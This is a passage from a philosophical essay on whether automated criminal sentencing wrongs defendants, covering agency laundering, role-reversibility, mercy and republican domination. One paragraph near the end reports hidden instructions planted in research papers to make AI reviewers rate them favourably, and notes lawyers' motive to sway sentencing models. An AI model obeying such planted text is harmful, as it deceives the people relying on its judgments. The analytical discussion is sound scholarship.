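People with real control over a decision can also use a system to avoid answering for it. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, by analogy with money laundering, which mixes illegal cash into the takings of a legitimate business. In their example, the chair of a university department wants to drop a subject and has the power to do so. To avoid the anger of the colleagues who teach it, she hands the decision to a committee she has filled with people she knows will drop it. When the colleagues complain, she says it was the committee's decision.

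They define agency laundering by five conditions, all of which the chair meets:

1. She is morally responsible for some matter, in this case the curriculum.
2. She makes sure that some other person, group or process helps to cause what happens.
3. She presents this other party as having morally important qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This hides how far she caused the result herself.
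5. She therefore fails to account properly for something she is responsible for.

Dropping the subject might have been the right decision. The chair acts wrongly because she prevents her colleagues from asking for her real reasons. Another chair might also expect a committee to drop the subject, but appoint one because she believes that departments should make such decisions together. She would not be laundering a decision, since she would only have to explain the appointment and could do so honestly.

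In *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, Rubel and colleagues accuse the Houston school district of laundering its responsibility for firing teachers. The district defended its scoring software as rigorous and reliable. But even if the software measured pupils' progress accurately, that didn't show that the teachers were responsible for the progress. The district decided to treat them as if they were. Rubel and colleagues don't make the same accusation against the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis. He referred to the risk score but also gave his own reasons, including other charges and Loomis's record under supervision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court requires judges to give independent reasons, which makes it harder for them to avoid responsibility by citing a score.

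Agency laundering differs from a responsibility gap because someone is responsible and is hiding it. But Rubel and colleagues point out that belief in a gap may make laundering easier. If a minister persuades the public that nobody can answer for what an algorithm does, he has an excuse for what an algorithm he chose does.

The woman would have a complaint of this kind if legislators had picked her sentencing system because they knew it was harsh, then told voters it was neutral science. She would have the same complaint if they had used a committee of hand-picked judges instead. If they openly explained what the system does and why they adopted it, they would not have disguised their choice, even though none of them had considered her case.

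## Reciprocity and membership: being judged by someone who could be judged

The judge who sends the woman to prison is subject to the same criminal code. If he stole a car, one of his colleagues could send him to prison too. A sentencing system can't steal a car, and it has no liberty for a court to take away. Some defenders of human judges think this difference gives her a reason to prefer the judge, even though he would give her the same four years.

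### Officials and citizens under one law

Tasioulas thinks the rule of law makes possible a valuable relationship between citizens and officials. He calls it reciprocity, an idea he takes partly from the legal philosophers Lon Fuller and John Finnis. Citizens read the law to work out how officials may treat them, and plan accordingly, while officials commit themselves to applying it. Each side uses its own reason and recognises that the other does the same. Tasioulas thinks this mutual recognition has value whether or not it leads to better decisions.

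His main example is a trial, because the two sides address each other. A defendant can argue that what she did was lawful, and the judge's reasons can show her that he considered her argument before rejecting it.

Tasioulas describes reciprocity at two levels. The first is between human beings, who can all ask what they have reason to do and try to do it. The second is between members of a political community, who do the same under their own law. At its best, that law makes general demands of reason specific to a time and place. For instance, everyone has reason not to endanger other people on the road, but each country has to settle which side to drive on. Tasioulas sees the jury as a way to bring citizens without legal training into this second kind of reciprocity. Making laws together would bring them further into it, though he counts that as part of democracy, not the rule of law.

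He accepts that reciprocity may lose most or all of its value if courts keep misapplying the law or the law is grossly unjust. A black South African convicted under the apartheid pass laws had little reason to value the magistrate's commitment to those laws.

Automating the woman's sentencing would not remove all the reciprocity from her case. The prosecutor, her lawyer and the judges who hear her appeal may still be people guided by the law, and the legislators who adopted the system live under the same code as she does. Whether the system could take part in this reciprocity depends on whether it can commit itself to the law. Tasioulas says it can't, so his argument from reciprocity is only as strong as that claim. The argument doesn't require the judge to be liable to punishment, because a judge with diplomatic immunity could still listen to the woman, apply the law in good faith and recognise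 her as someone who can reason.

### A verdict as the community's judgment on itself

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the American legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend human judgment in a way that doesn't depend on machines making mistakes, because they expect machines to make fewer of them. Their defence is based on role-reversibility, the condition that whoever judges could in turn be subject to the same kind of judgment.

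The argument starts from the idea that citizens of a democracy govern themselves, and so share responsibility for judgments rather than receiving them from an oracle. A judge should therefore be able to see a sentence as enforcing limits that the citizens, including him, have set for themselves, and the defendant should be able to see the process as one that citizens carry out themselves. Both should be able to see it as chance which of them is judging and which is being judged today. Neither can honestly think this unless each could have been in the other's place. A machine could never have been in the defendant's place, so on this view its sentence isn't one that the community passes on itself.

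A judge who thinks "there but for the grace of God" may also take more care. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that role-reversibility is intrinsically valuable, even if it never makes a decision more accurate.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson take the criminal jury as their model. Jurors leave their jobs for a few days, reach a verdict and go home, and any of them might later be judged by a jury. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that this possibility explains some of the jury's main features and is one of the best reasons to keep juries, though they don't claim it is why juries came into being. In a draft that Jotwell quotes, they write that jurors respond to judging someone "as humans, not as officials". They think this makes the trial a democratic act and acknowledges what judgment does to people, even if a judge sitting alone would have reached the same verdict.

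An American case from 1880 lends them some support. A jury had convicted Taylor Strauder, a black man, of murder in West Virginia, where the law allowed only white men to serve as jurors. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction without asking whether the verdict was wrong. It said that the law practically branded black citizens as inferior. So excluding people from judging can wrong them even if the jurors reach the right verdict. But the exclusion was an insult because white men kept the power that the law denied to Strauder, whereas a sentencing system that replaced every human judge would take that power from everyone.

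The example of the jury also does little to support the woman's complaint, which is about her sentence. In most places jurors decide only whether someone is guilty, though Texas lets some defendants have a jury set the sentence. If a jury convicted her, her fellow citizens had already judged her before the system set her sentence at four years. Most defendants don't get a jury trial. In the American federal courts, well over nine in ten convictions follow a guilty plea.

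### Robot defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson end by saying, partly as a joke, that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors and robot judges when it has robot defendants. This follows from their argument. They object to a judge that nobody could put on trial, and the objection would not apply to a machine that could stand trial.

A court can already order a company to delete a piece of software, but that would punish the company. To be a defendant in the relevant sense, the software would need something of its own to lose. Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, argues that courts can't truly punish a robot, because it feels no regret or dismay at losing its liberty or money and could only simulate remorse.

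Even a robot with feelings might not be liable to the woman's sentence. Four years in prison take time she could have spent with her children or at work, and she won't get it back. A robot switched off and restarted four years later might have lost nothing. The argument also requires that the robot belong to the community that sets limits on itself, and that the woman be eligible to judge the robot in return. A machine that met these conditions would be closer to a fellow citizen than to the system in her case.

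### Judges who will never be defendants

Role-reversibility comes from Aristotle's description of democracy as ruling and being ruled in turn. Sparks and Jayaram say it traditionally checked power, since people who live under their own decisions have a reason not to make them too harsh. But they point out that judges and defendants rarely change places. Judges often serve for many years and mostly judge people much less fortunate than themselves.

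Judges are occasionally tried for crimes themselves. In 2011 an American federal court sentenced Mark Ciavarella, a former juvenile court judge in Pennsylvania, to 28 years in prison. He had taken secret payments from the builder and the co-owner of private detention centres while locking up large numbers of children, often for trivial offences. The possibility of prison had not made him lenient with them, and he could never have been in exactly their position, because juvenile courts don't try people his age.

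Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require only that the roles could have been reversed. If this means just that the judge has to obey the criminal law, nearly every judge in a democracy qualifies, however rich and secure, but few do if it means that the judge runs a real risk of prosecution. It might also mean that the judge could have had the defendant's life, but Sparks and Jayaram argue that this is too weak. They describe a society where officials pick some children at random to become rulers for life, with wide discretion over what the law means. Any of their subjects could have been a ruler instead, but it is hard to see the rulers' decisions as the outcome of democracy.

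One obvious reply is that role-reversibility comes in degrees, and this society has less of it than one where people move in and out of powerful jobs. Sparks and Jayaram answer that very little of government outside the jury has much of it. Anyone who objects to automated sentences on this ground must therefore have a similar objection to much of what human officials do.

A defender could accept this and say that rich judges are a problem that a machine would make worse. That is consistent, but it makes the woman's complaint seem minor. If her judge had almost no chance of ever being in her position, she loses little reciprocity when a system with no chance at all replaces him.

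The society with rulers chosen by lot may also seem undemocratic because no elected body controls the rulers, which has nothing to do with changing places. American federal judges also hold office for life and have wide discretion, but most Americans think of them as part of a democracy, presumably because elected politicians appoint them and can rewrite the statutes they apply. A legislature could have at least as much control over a sentencing system. Sparks and Jayaram themselves prefer a version of role-reversibility in which citizens can blame the officials who judge them, which doesn't require anyone to change places.

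### Serving the same ends in another way

Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who devised the Martian judge and the syntax monster, does not favor AI judges, but he rejects this argument against them in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023). He accepts that democracy requires role-reversibility as long as the judges are human. But he thinks role-reversibility is a formal ideal that matters because of the substantive ends it serves, and AI judges might serve those ends without it. He draws the general lesson that a disruptive technology can separate a form from its purpose, even when the two have gone together for so long that people have stopped distinguishing them.

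Suppose a king makes his cook taste every dish before it leaves the kitchen. The rule discourages the cook from poisoning anyone and lets him notice if he has used too much salt. If a machine did the cooking, the king wouldn't need the rule to protect him from a grudge, but he would still want someone to check the salt. Similarly, a judge who stood above the law might be harsh because he would never suffer the penalties himself. A sentencing system has no comfort of its own to protect, but it does need accurate information about what prison does to people, which former prisoners could supply better than most judges.

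Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that role-reversibility is part of self-rule rather than a means to it, because citizens rule themselves only if they do the judging. But suppose the system sentences everyone who breaks the law, including the legislators who adopted it. Any of those legislators can say that the woman's four-year sentence enforces a limit they accept for themselves, and that she happens to be the one who broke it. She can't say that another citizen happens to be judging her, because no citizen is. So the people who make the law are still subject to it, and that may be the more important half of what Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want. Most people would object far more to a country that exempted its ministers from the criminal law than to one where speed cameras caught ministers along with everyone else.

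### Mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) defended the idea in a new way in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, published on the same day as the objection. They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. If they are right, mercy is at least one end that AI judges can't serve by other means.

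Judges who can imagine themselves on trial are plausibly more willing to spare others. But this is a claim about psychology, and people in no danger of changing places with those they judge have often shown mercy or been asked to. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez trace their view back through Aristotle to the early Greek philosopher Anaximander, and forward to the Roman philosopher Seneca, who addressed his treatise on mercy to the emperor Nero. According to Merlin CCC's *Seneca on Clemency, or Mercy* (2023), the treatise begins with how mercy would make Nero more loved and better obeyed, and less hated and plotted against. No ordinary Roman could have put Nero on trial, so Seneca evidently thought that a ruler could be merciful to people who would never judge him.

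In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house could carry the death penalty, and jurors often saved a thief's life by finding that the goods were worth 39. The jurist William Blackstone called such verdicts "pious perjury". Jurors had to own a certain amount of property, so most of the thieves they saved could never have served on a jury.

The claim that nobody can automate mercy depends on what mercy is. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brennan-Marquez has since made a more cautious claim. In a lecture that February, he argued that mercy is "far harder to automate" than justice because it is by definition undeserved and legal rules can't fully explain it. But a system that learns from examples may be able to do things that are hard to express as rules.

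Tasioulas thinks legal rules can be merciful, as when sentencing guidelines treat an offender's repentance as a ground for a shorter term. He also denies that people who depart from a rule out of mercy must be acting without reasons. If mercy means responding to certain reasons for leniency, a good enough system could presumably give the same sentences as a merciful judge.

The claim that a machine can't be merciful is more plausible if mercy is something one person does for another. A lender who cancels a poor man's debt out of pity shows him mercy. If the bank's computer loses the record of the debt, the man is just as free of it, but nobody has shown him mercy. Similarly, a sentencing system that shortened a defendant's term without any concern for her would be lenient but not merciful.

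Still, the judge in the matched cases also gave her four years, so she lost only the chance of mercy, not any mercy he would have shown. If mercy is undeserved by definition, she can't complain that she didn't receive any, but she might have a claim that someone should consider her plea. In a 1998 case about a death row prisoner in Ohio, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor of the US Supreme Court wrote that courts might have to step in if an official decided on clemency by flipping a coin. On O'Connor's view, the prisoner had some right to a proper process even though he had no right to clemency. A government could automate sentences and still respect such a right by keeping a human official who reads petitions for pardon.

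### Whether mercy belongs in a courtroom

Some philosophers would count a machine's inability to show mercy in its favour. Tasioulas reports that Kant thought showing mercy to offenders was the greatest injustice, except in narrow cases of crimes against the sovereign, and that Bentham and Hegel broadly shared his doubts. The eighteenth-century Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria wanted clemency in the legal code rather than in particular judgments.

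The American philosopher Jeffrie Murphy stated the difficulty as a dilemma in the 1980s. If something about the woman makes three years the right sentence, a judge who gives her three years is only being just, and if four years is right, he is being unjust. A lender can cancel a debt because the money is his, but the judge has no such right over her punishment, because he has undertaken to apply the law on everyone's behalf.

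A defender of mercy can answer that more than one prison term would often be just. If any term between three and four years would be just, a judge who chooses three out of compassion wrongs nobody. Tasioulas has himself defended a strong role for mercy in court, though he acknowledges that it is deeply contested. But another offender with an identical case may get four years because the judge didn't like him. In the war crimes experiment, the judges who were kinder to the sympathetic defendant may have thought they were being merciful, but the unsympathetic defendant would have called it favouritism. So mercy gives some support to keeping human judges, but only for people who think its benefit to those who receive it outweighs the unfairness to those who don't.

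### Foreign judges and foreign defendants

When people say they want one of their own to judge them, they may mean a human being or a member of their political community. A machine is neither, so comparing it with an ordinary judge can't show which of the two matters. Cases with human judges from outside the community are more useful.

Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution, adopted as part of the 1995 peace agreement, gave three of the nine seats on the Constitutional Court to foreigners, whom the president of the European Court of Human Rights selects. They may not be citizens of Bosnia or of any neighbouring state. Belonging to none of the communities that had just fought the war was a qualification for these seats.

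At the International Criminal Court in 2012, judges from Britain, Costa Rica and Bolivia convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of using children as soldiers. The judges and Lubanga belonged to different political communities. But the court takes judges only from countries that have joined it, and it can try those countries' citizens, so in principle the roles could have been reversed.

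The Nuremberg tribunal of 1945 and 1946 could not have tried its own judges, because it could try only people who had acted for the European Axis powers. One of its judges was Soviet, and it convicted German leaders of waging aggressive war against Poland, which the Soviet Union had also invaded in 1939. Many people who thought the defendants were guilty were still uneasy about this. Their unease is probably the best evidence that it matters, apart from the outcome, whether judges could be judged themselves. But they were uneasy because the victors had exempted themselves. An automated sentencing system has no crimes of its own to answer for, so it raises this problem only if the people who control it are exempt.

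National courts try non-citizens who cannot serve on their juries. If a German tourist in Ohio runs over a cyclist, an American jury may decide whether she committed a crime. From the fourteenth century until 1870, English law let foreign defendants ask for a jury that was half foreign. This may have reduced prejudice, but few people now think a fair court wrongs foreigners by trying them without such a jury.

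### Humanity or membership

Membership fits Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument best, because their idea is that a community governs itself. But if only members had a claim to a human judge, a state could keep human judges for its citizens and automate the trials of foreigners. An asylum seeker would have one of the weakest claims, although a refusal might matter more to her than four years in prison would. Most defenders of human decisions would want to protect her first. They could say that everyone who has to obey a country's laws, including tourists, counts as a member for this purpose. That would give foreign defendants a claim to a human judge, but it wouldn't explain why foreign judges are acceptable.

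The alternative is to rely on common humanity, as Pasquale does in part when he writes in Jotwell that litigants need someone who can grasp "on a visceral level" what prison or losing their benefits is like. This covers the Costa Rican judge and the asylum seeker, but it has little to do with democracy. It also needs an account of what matters about being human. Tasioulas suggests that a shared human nature helps people interpret one another, which is a reason to expect human judges to understand defendants better. But he mainly emphasizes the capacity to reason and to be guided by law, which a being from another species or some future machine could also have.

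His two levels can also be combined. A judge from the woman's own country offers her reciprocity at both levels, a foreign judge offers it only as a fellow rational being, and the sentencing system offers it at neither. This explains why a foreign judge can be acceptable even if a local one would have been better. It also means her claim to a human judge, if she has one, can't come from membership, since she could lose that part of reciprocity without anyone wronging her.

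Membership may give a community, rather than the person being judged, a reason to want its own judges. In 1993 the Privy Council, a court in London that heard final appeals from Jamaica, ruled that the country could not hang Earl Pratt and Ivan Morgan after they had spent some fourteen years on death row. Caribbean politicians complained that outsiders were deciding how their countries punished murderers. The ruling saved Pratt and Morgan's lives, so they had no reason to object to being judged by outsiders.

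## Domination: the argument that automation treats people more as equals

A judge who can give the woman four years in prison can also give her two or six. A stranger therefore has the power to keep her in prison for up to four years longer than the law requires. If an automated system sets her sentence, no judge has that power over her. Some philosophers conclude that it does matter who decides, but that the defendant with a human judge is the one who has a complaint.

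### Dependence on things and on people

In *Emile*, his 1762 book on education, the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished dependence on things, which comes from nature, from dependence on people, which comes from society. He thought dependence on things does not harm freedom, while dependence on people corrupts masters and slaves alike.

Rousseau thought people could naturally put up with "the nature of things, but not with the ill-will of another". He therefore advised tutors to let a small child run into physical obstacles instead of giving him orders. He also thought a child would accept being told that there is none left of something he wants, unless he suspected a lie.

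Rousseau also thought that if no human power could break a country's laws, just as none can break the laws of nature, living under them would be like depending on things rather than on people. But people have to apply the laws, and whoever applies them has some power over everyone else. Software that applied the law without anyone choosing the result might come closer to what Rousseau wanted.

### What domination is

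The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit developed a similar idea into a theory of freedom, which he calls republican after ancient Rome, not any modern party. Its central example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. Nobody interferes with the slave, but Pettit says the master still dominates him, because the slave acts by permission that the master could withdraw at any time.

On Pettit's account, domination requires an agent who can intentionally interfere in someone's choices and whose power to do so is uncontrolled. The power is uncontrolled if the agent can use it more or less as he pleases. An economic system or a storm can constrain people without dominating them, because neither is an agent with intentions.

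In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit gives the example of an employer who can fire a worker for speaking out about the government. He may let her say what she likes at election time, but she still depends on his will. This is true even if she doesn't know he has this power, but he has to know, because someone who is unaware that he could interfere isn't really able to.

Pettit asks for people to be protected in their basic liberties, since nobody can be safe from every possible interference. These are the choices that matter most for a good life in a particular society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. People have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which he calls the eyeball test. Because the test depends on whether there is good reason for fear, a timid citizen can pass it while fearing a harmless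 neighbour, and a slave fails it even if he is too brave to fear his master.

### Finishing what the rule of law begins

Sparks and Jayaram argue that anyone who accepts this account should welcome automated officials. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Officials dominate people if they can interfere with them as they please.
2. The rule of law reduces this domination by making officials follow general rules instead of their own wishes.
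3. Rules can't apply themselves, though. Someone has to decide whether a rule covers a case and what it requires, and where the rule is vague or allows a range of outcomes, the official's own will fills the gap.
4. An automated system has no will or intentions, so it can't dominate anyone. It also leaves less room for decisions to vary from one official to another, and nobody has to please it.
5. Automation therefore goes further in the direction that the rule of law already takes.

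Pettit would reject the third step as it stands, because he thinks discretion is harmless under certain conditions. People must be able to contest the decision, and the state must punish abuse. People must also have good reason, by local standards, to trust the official. Citizens need equal influence over the laws that bind the official, and those laws must rest on reasons that everyone can accept. When these conditions hold, someone who dislikes a decision has had bad luck but isn't at the mercy of a hostile will. Pettit gives the example of a resident who learns that the government will build a prison near her home, which she can regard as tough luck if the system works properly.

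### A search in the street

Sparks and Jayaram use police searches to test Pettit's conditions. In 1963 a detective in Cleveland watched John Terry and another man walk past a shop window and look in, about a dozen times between them. The detective suspected they were planning a robbery, patted Terry down and found a gun. The US Supreme Court upheld the search in 1968, and American police may now stop people on "reasonable suspicion", which is less than they need for an arrest. Justice William Douglas dissented, warning of a country where police could seize a man "whenever they do not like the cut of his jib".

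Even if citizens adopted this standard with equal influence, for reasons they all accept, and could challenge any search in court, the standard would still be vague, so courts would often defer to the officer's judgment. A man walking home late at night would therefore have reason to be polite to the officer who stops him, even if the questions are insulting. He may not suspect the officer of ill will, but Sparks and Jayaram reply that this doesn't help, because domination is exposure to another person's will, even a good will like the kind master's.

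Pettit could answer that the officer is much less free than a slave's master. The officer needs grounds for the search, and a judge may later throw out the evidence. If supervisors reviewed every stop and disciplined officers for baseless ones, the man would have less reason to be deferential. So the search shows that formal rights to complain may not be enough to control discretion, but not that all discretion dominates people.

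Sparks and Jayaram also reply, more practically, that governments rarely meet Pettit's conditions, especially the one about trust. In 2011 the New York police made about 685,000 stops, and nearly nine in ten led to neither an arrest nor a summons. More than half of the people they stopped were black. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, asks whether members of minorities who live in fear of rogue police officers are unfree because they believe they are. She answers with a qualified yes, which depends partly on what they can reasonably believe about the risk.

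Sparks and Jayaram argue that automation now offers an alternative to official discretion. They are answering a possible defense of discretion, that it can't be avoided because citizens would dominate one another without police and judges, which would be worse. Airports already have something like this alternative, since every passenger walks through the same metal detector and doesn't need to win an official's favor. But when the alarm sounds, a guard still carries out the search and can be gentle or rough. Automating the decision to search therefore removes only one of the guard's powers over the passenger.

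### Robes, badges and the dead

The American philosopher Niko Kolodny (2023) thinks people object to something slightly different. In *The Pecking Order*, he argues that everyone has a claim not to stand beneath another person in a social hierarchy. Someone can stand beneath another person because that person has power over her, has more power than she does over third parties, or gets more regard than she does without deserving it.

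Not every inequality of this kind is objectionable. Passengers have to obey a flight attendant, but only on the plane, and pupils have to obey a teacher, but only about certain things. Kolodny calls such limits tempering factors. State power has few of them, since it reaches nearly everywhere and people can't easily leave. On his view, only human beings can rank above one another, so the state itself can't be anyone's superior. But he points out that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", and those people can be superior to others.

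Sparks and Jayaram also take from Kolodny's *Rule Over None II* (2014) the point that people can have equal influence over a decision either because everyone has some, as in a vote, or because no one has any, as in a lottery. An advantage of the lottery is that no group can capture it. Old laws have a similar advantage, because the people who made them are dead and have no continuing social relations with anyone. For example, obeying England's Treason Act of 1351 today does not make anyone socially inferior to Edward III.

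The dead can't apply the laws they made, so living officials have to. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that a machine could apply those laws instead, and that a machine, like the dead, is nobody's social superior. A defendant may fear its decision, but she doesn't rank below it.

Thomas Jefferson objected to rule by the dead. In 1789 he proposed that laws should expire after about nineteen years, because he thought each generation should govern itself. His objection doesn't refute Kolodny's point, since he didn't claim that the dead were superior to the living, but it does suggest that people can have too little say even without a social superior. A legislature could meet the objection by regularly reviewing its sentencing system, but those legislators would be alive and would have the power that the comparison with the dead was supposed to remove.

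Kolodny describes another way to stop officials from being superiors, which doesn't require machines. Officials can have good impersonal reasons for their power and use it only for such reasons. They can live under their own decisions, answer to citizens for what they do, and be subject to everyone's equal influence. Pettit complains that Kolodny leaves it unclear whether the constitution must force officials to behave this way or whether it is enough that they choose to. Either way, a conscientious judge in a good democracy might not be the woman's superior. Automation would then remove only a risk of inferiority, since she would not actually have been the judge's inferior.

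In *The Rule of Law and Equality*, Gowder defends the rule of law as a protection against hierarchies of status. As Sparks and Jayaram explain his view, officials must follow existing rules in good faith, draw no irrelevant distinctions between people, explain how the rules apply to each case, and listen to arguments about it. Sparks and Jayaram make a good case that a machine never acts in bad faith and can be limited to relevant factors. They say much less about explanation, and an opaque system that can't explain its decisions might treat people less like equals than an ordinary judge does.

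### Whose will the system carries out

A system with no will of its own may still carry out someone else's will. Rousseau's tutor is an early example. He gives the child no orders but arranges the obstacles the child meets. Rousseau advises him to control everything around the child while letting the child believe he is in charge. A government could use software in the same way. *A More Equal Future?*, from the Safra Center for Ethics, argues that the effects of machine learning on equality depend on the people who design and deploy it.

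Sparks and Jayaram reply that even a selfish lawmaker does less harm through general rules than through case-by-case decisions. They quote the political theorist Frank Lovett, who argues that once a powerful group publishes its rules, the people under it know what to expect, can make plans, and don't need to go out of their way to win favour. The woman's legislators may have had bad motives, but none of them was making a decision about her in particular.

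Most republicans would want more than this, and so do Sparks and Jayaram. They accept that a bank's lending software may carry out the will of the bankers, since customers didn't choose the bankers and may be unable to contest the result. But they argue that a public system carries out the public's purposes rather than an official's if elected representatives adopt it, citizens can challenge its decisions, and it gives weight only to factors that everyone can accept.

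Pettit sets much the same conditions for human discretion. If these conditions stop software from carrying out the will of its makers, it is fair to ask why they don't also stop a judge from dominating the woman. Sparks and Jayaram can answer that the judge makes a fresh choice about her, while the makers chose once for everyone. This answer holds only if nobody can adjust the system for a particular case. If an engineer could secretly add a year to his former wife's sentence, he would dominate her on Pettit's account, even if he never used that power. He would also have it over every defendant in the country, whereas a judge has it only over those who come to his court.

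A court could reduce the danger by publishing the software, recording every change and letting no one make changes alone. Writing a system also makes some choices explicit. In a book discussed in Boston Review (2024), Josh Simons argues that algorithms force institutions to decide deliberately about matters that might otherwise have seemed neutral. Judges can each quietly decide how much a previous conviction should count, but the designers of a sentencing system have to either choose the weight themselves or train the system on examples that determine it. If they train it on examples, they may not know exactly how much weight it gives a conviction.

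### Domination without a dominator

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most republicans hold that only an agent, meaning something with a general ability to act on its beliefs and desires, can dominate anyone. Some deny this, and the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke argues in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020) that focusing on individual agents misses much of the problem.

Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, explains how Gädeke distinguishes two kinds of power that a mugger with a gun in a park might have. If he can rob a man only because they happen to be alone, his power is opportunistic, and it ends when someone turns up and stops him. If he can attack a woman because their society doesn't take attacks on women seriously, his power is robust. Gädeke counts only robust power as domination, but Pettit thinks a mugger who takes advantage of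 an unusual opportunity can dominate his victim too.

Gädeke adds that a woman in such a society suffers what she calls systemic domination even if she never meets a mugger, because the norms around her already limit what she can do. Pettit would say only that she is at risk of domination. *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021) goes further than Gädeke in holding that institutions themselves dominate people, as slavery dominates the slave.

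If this is right, removing the judge's discretion may achieve little. A sentencing system could consistently apply a law that punishes poor people's offences more severely than similar offences by the rich. Sparks and Jayaram concede that on Gädeke's view republicans would have no special reason to favour automation, and rely on the argument from social equality instead.

In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) questions whether Gädeke is describing domination. In her example, a taxi driver passes a black passenger and picks up a white one further down the queue. The driver hasn't interfered with the black passenger's choices, and the white passenger may have no power over the black passenger. Kolodny thinks it is clearer to say that society treats the black passenger as inferior. That seems right, but it makes little practical difference here,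 because software can reproduce the injury whatever people call it.

### Status instead of discretion

The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao, whom Sparks and Jayaram quote, also thinks republicans worry too much about power. He argues that the law of slavery is objectionable because it classes the slave as the master's inferior, not because it leaves the slave open to interference. On this view, the woman needn't worry about a judge's discretion as long as the law gives judges the same discretion over everyone and doesn't class some defendants as inferior to others.

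Chiao is right that status can matter separately from power. Kolodny asks readers to imagine a country that punishes assaults on white people more severely than assaults on black people, though the two punishments deter equally well. Black people there are as safe as white people, but the law is still an insult to them. An automated court that applied these penalties perfectly would only make the insult more consistent.

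Power also matters separately from status. A town's laws might declare everyone equal but let the sheriff lock up anyone he liked for a week. He could do this to the mayor as easily as to a beggar, so the law wouldn't place the beggar below the mayor. Both would still have good reason to try to please him. Sparks and Jayaram can therefore accept much of what Chiao claims about slavery and still hold that official discretion is a problem.

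### Software that doesn't behave like a rule

Sparks and Jayaram's argument fits a red-light camera well. The camera applies a rule that anyone can read, and a driver can't avoid a ticket by being polite to it. They claim the same for automated systems in general, and say that what happens to a person would never depend on the system's mood or on showing it enough deference.

This is less certain for large language models. They usually choose words partly at random, so the same file can produce different answers, and small changes in wording can also change the answer. A court could hold the random element constant and stop updating the model, but defendants still couldn't look up the rule. A certain style of writing might also get better results from the model. In July 2025 Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers telling AI reviewers to rate the papers favorably.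 Lawyers would have an even stronger motive to find out what sways a sentencing model.

A system can be unpredictable without dominating anyone, however. A defendant who words her statement to suit a model is adjusting to something more like a mechanism than a person. It may be unfair that she has to, but it isn't humiliating in the way that flattering a judge can be. So newer systems may keep the advantage of having no will while losing much of the consistency and predictability that Sparks and Jayaram also claim for automation.

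Posner and Saran's results with GPT-5 suggest that the loss needn't be large, but their traffic case had a legally correct answer. The choice between a three-year and a four-year prison sentence often has none, and judges have the most discretion in such choices.

### A machine with a will

The argument also depends on the machine not being an agent. In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram set aside highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, which they consider remote from their concerns. They published the article in January 2022, before there were AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks for their users.

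Pettit's own definition of an agent is undemanding, since a system qualifies if it can reliably bring about some goal as circumstances vary, guided by its representation of those circumstances. In *Group Agency* (2011), he and Christian List gave the example of a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. He now distinguishes agents that make new plans for new situations from agents, such as a team of lifeguards, that only follow ready-made plans. He thinks even the lifeguards could dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

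Pettit doesn't apply this definition to AI. A program that reads a file and prints a number probably isn't an agent by his standard, because it doesn't pursue any result in the world. A system that was told to reduce crime and decided for itself whom to lock up, and for how long, might well be one. It would dominate people if nobody could effectively control it. Under the control of courts and legislators, it would be in much the same position as a judge, so automation would no longer have a special advantage.

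The argument from equality might still hold if the machine had a will, because Kolodny thinks only natural persons can be superiors, so even that machine couldn't rank above the woman. But he defends this mainly by pointing out how odd it is to rank a person against a collective body such as a state. It is less odd to rank her against a single artificial being that gives orders, expects obedience and notices disobedience.

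Tasioulas and Susienka, who defend human judges, object that machines can't take responsibility for a decision. A machine that could would need something like a will, and it could then dominate people as well. So a machine that met their objection would probably not satisfy Sparks and Jayaram, because the features that made it answerable to the woman would also make her dependent on its will.

### The judge's four years and the system's

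Under the argument from domination, a judge's sentence and an automated one can differ in a way that matters even when the sentences are the same. A power can dominate someone even if its holder uses it well. The judge who chose the right sentence could have chosen a worse one, just as the kind master could have picked up a whip. If Sparks and Jayaram are right, Volokh is wrong to think that only the result matters, and people who want a human judge are wrong about which of the two sentences should worry them.

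The strength of the woman's complaint against the judge depends on how much control other people have over him. He had little power over her if an appeal court would correct any sentence more than a few months from the usual one, but a great deal if it would accept any lawful term. American appeal courts usually give trial judges wide latitude over sentences, so the worry is realistic. But the law capped her term at six years and the judge had to give reasons, so she had far more protection than any slave had.

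Sentencing by lot shows that a defendant is owed more than freedom from domination. A lottery, like a computer, has no will, and she can't be socially inferior to it. If domination were the only issue, she would have no more reason to object to the lottery than to a careful system that weighed her case. A fixed table of sentences would also protect her from the judge's will, without any computer. Software improves on the table only if it takes account of as much about her as a judge would, while still leaving nobody free to choose her sentence.

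Even when a decision is automated, somebody may still be free to choose the result. Critics of the American federal sentencing guidelines complained that the guidelines took power from judges and gave it to prosecutors, who decide on the charges. Automating only the sentence could also shift power to prosecutors. People who care about answerability want a human reviewer who can change the result, but that reviewer would again have power over the person decided about.

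Sparks and Jayaram themselves aren't sure that people should give up having officials they can blame. Letting each defendant choose in advance between a judge and the system might ease the conflict. Being able to escape someone's power is one of Kolodny's tempering factors, and a judge the woman could have refused would have less power over her than one she had to accept.

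## Fair procedure: what it requires, and whether a machine can provide it

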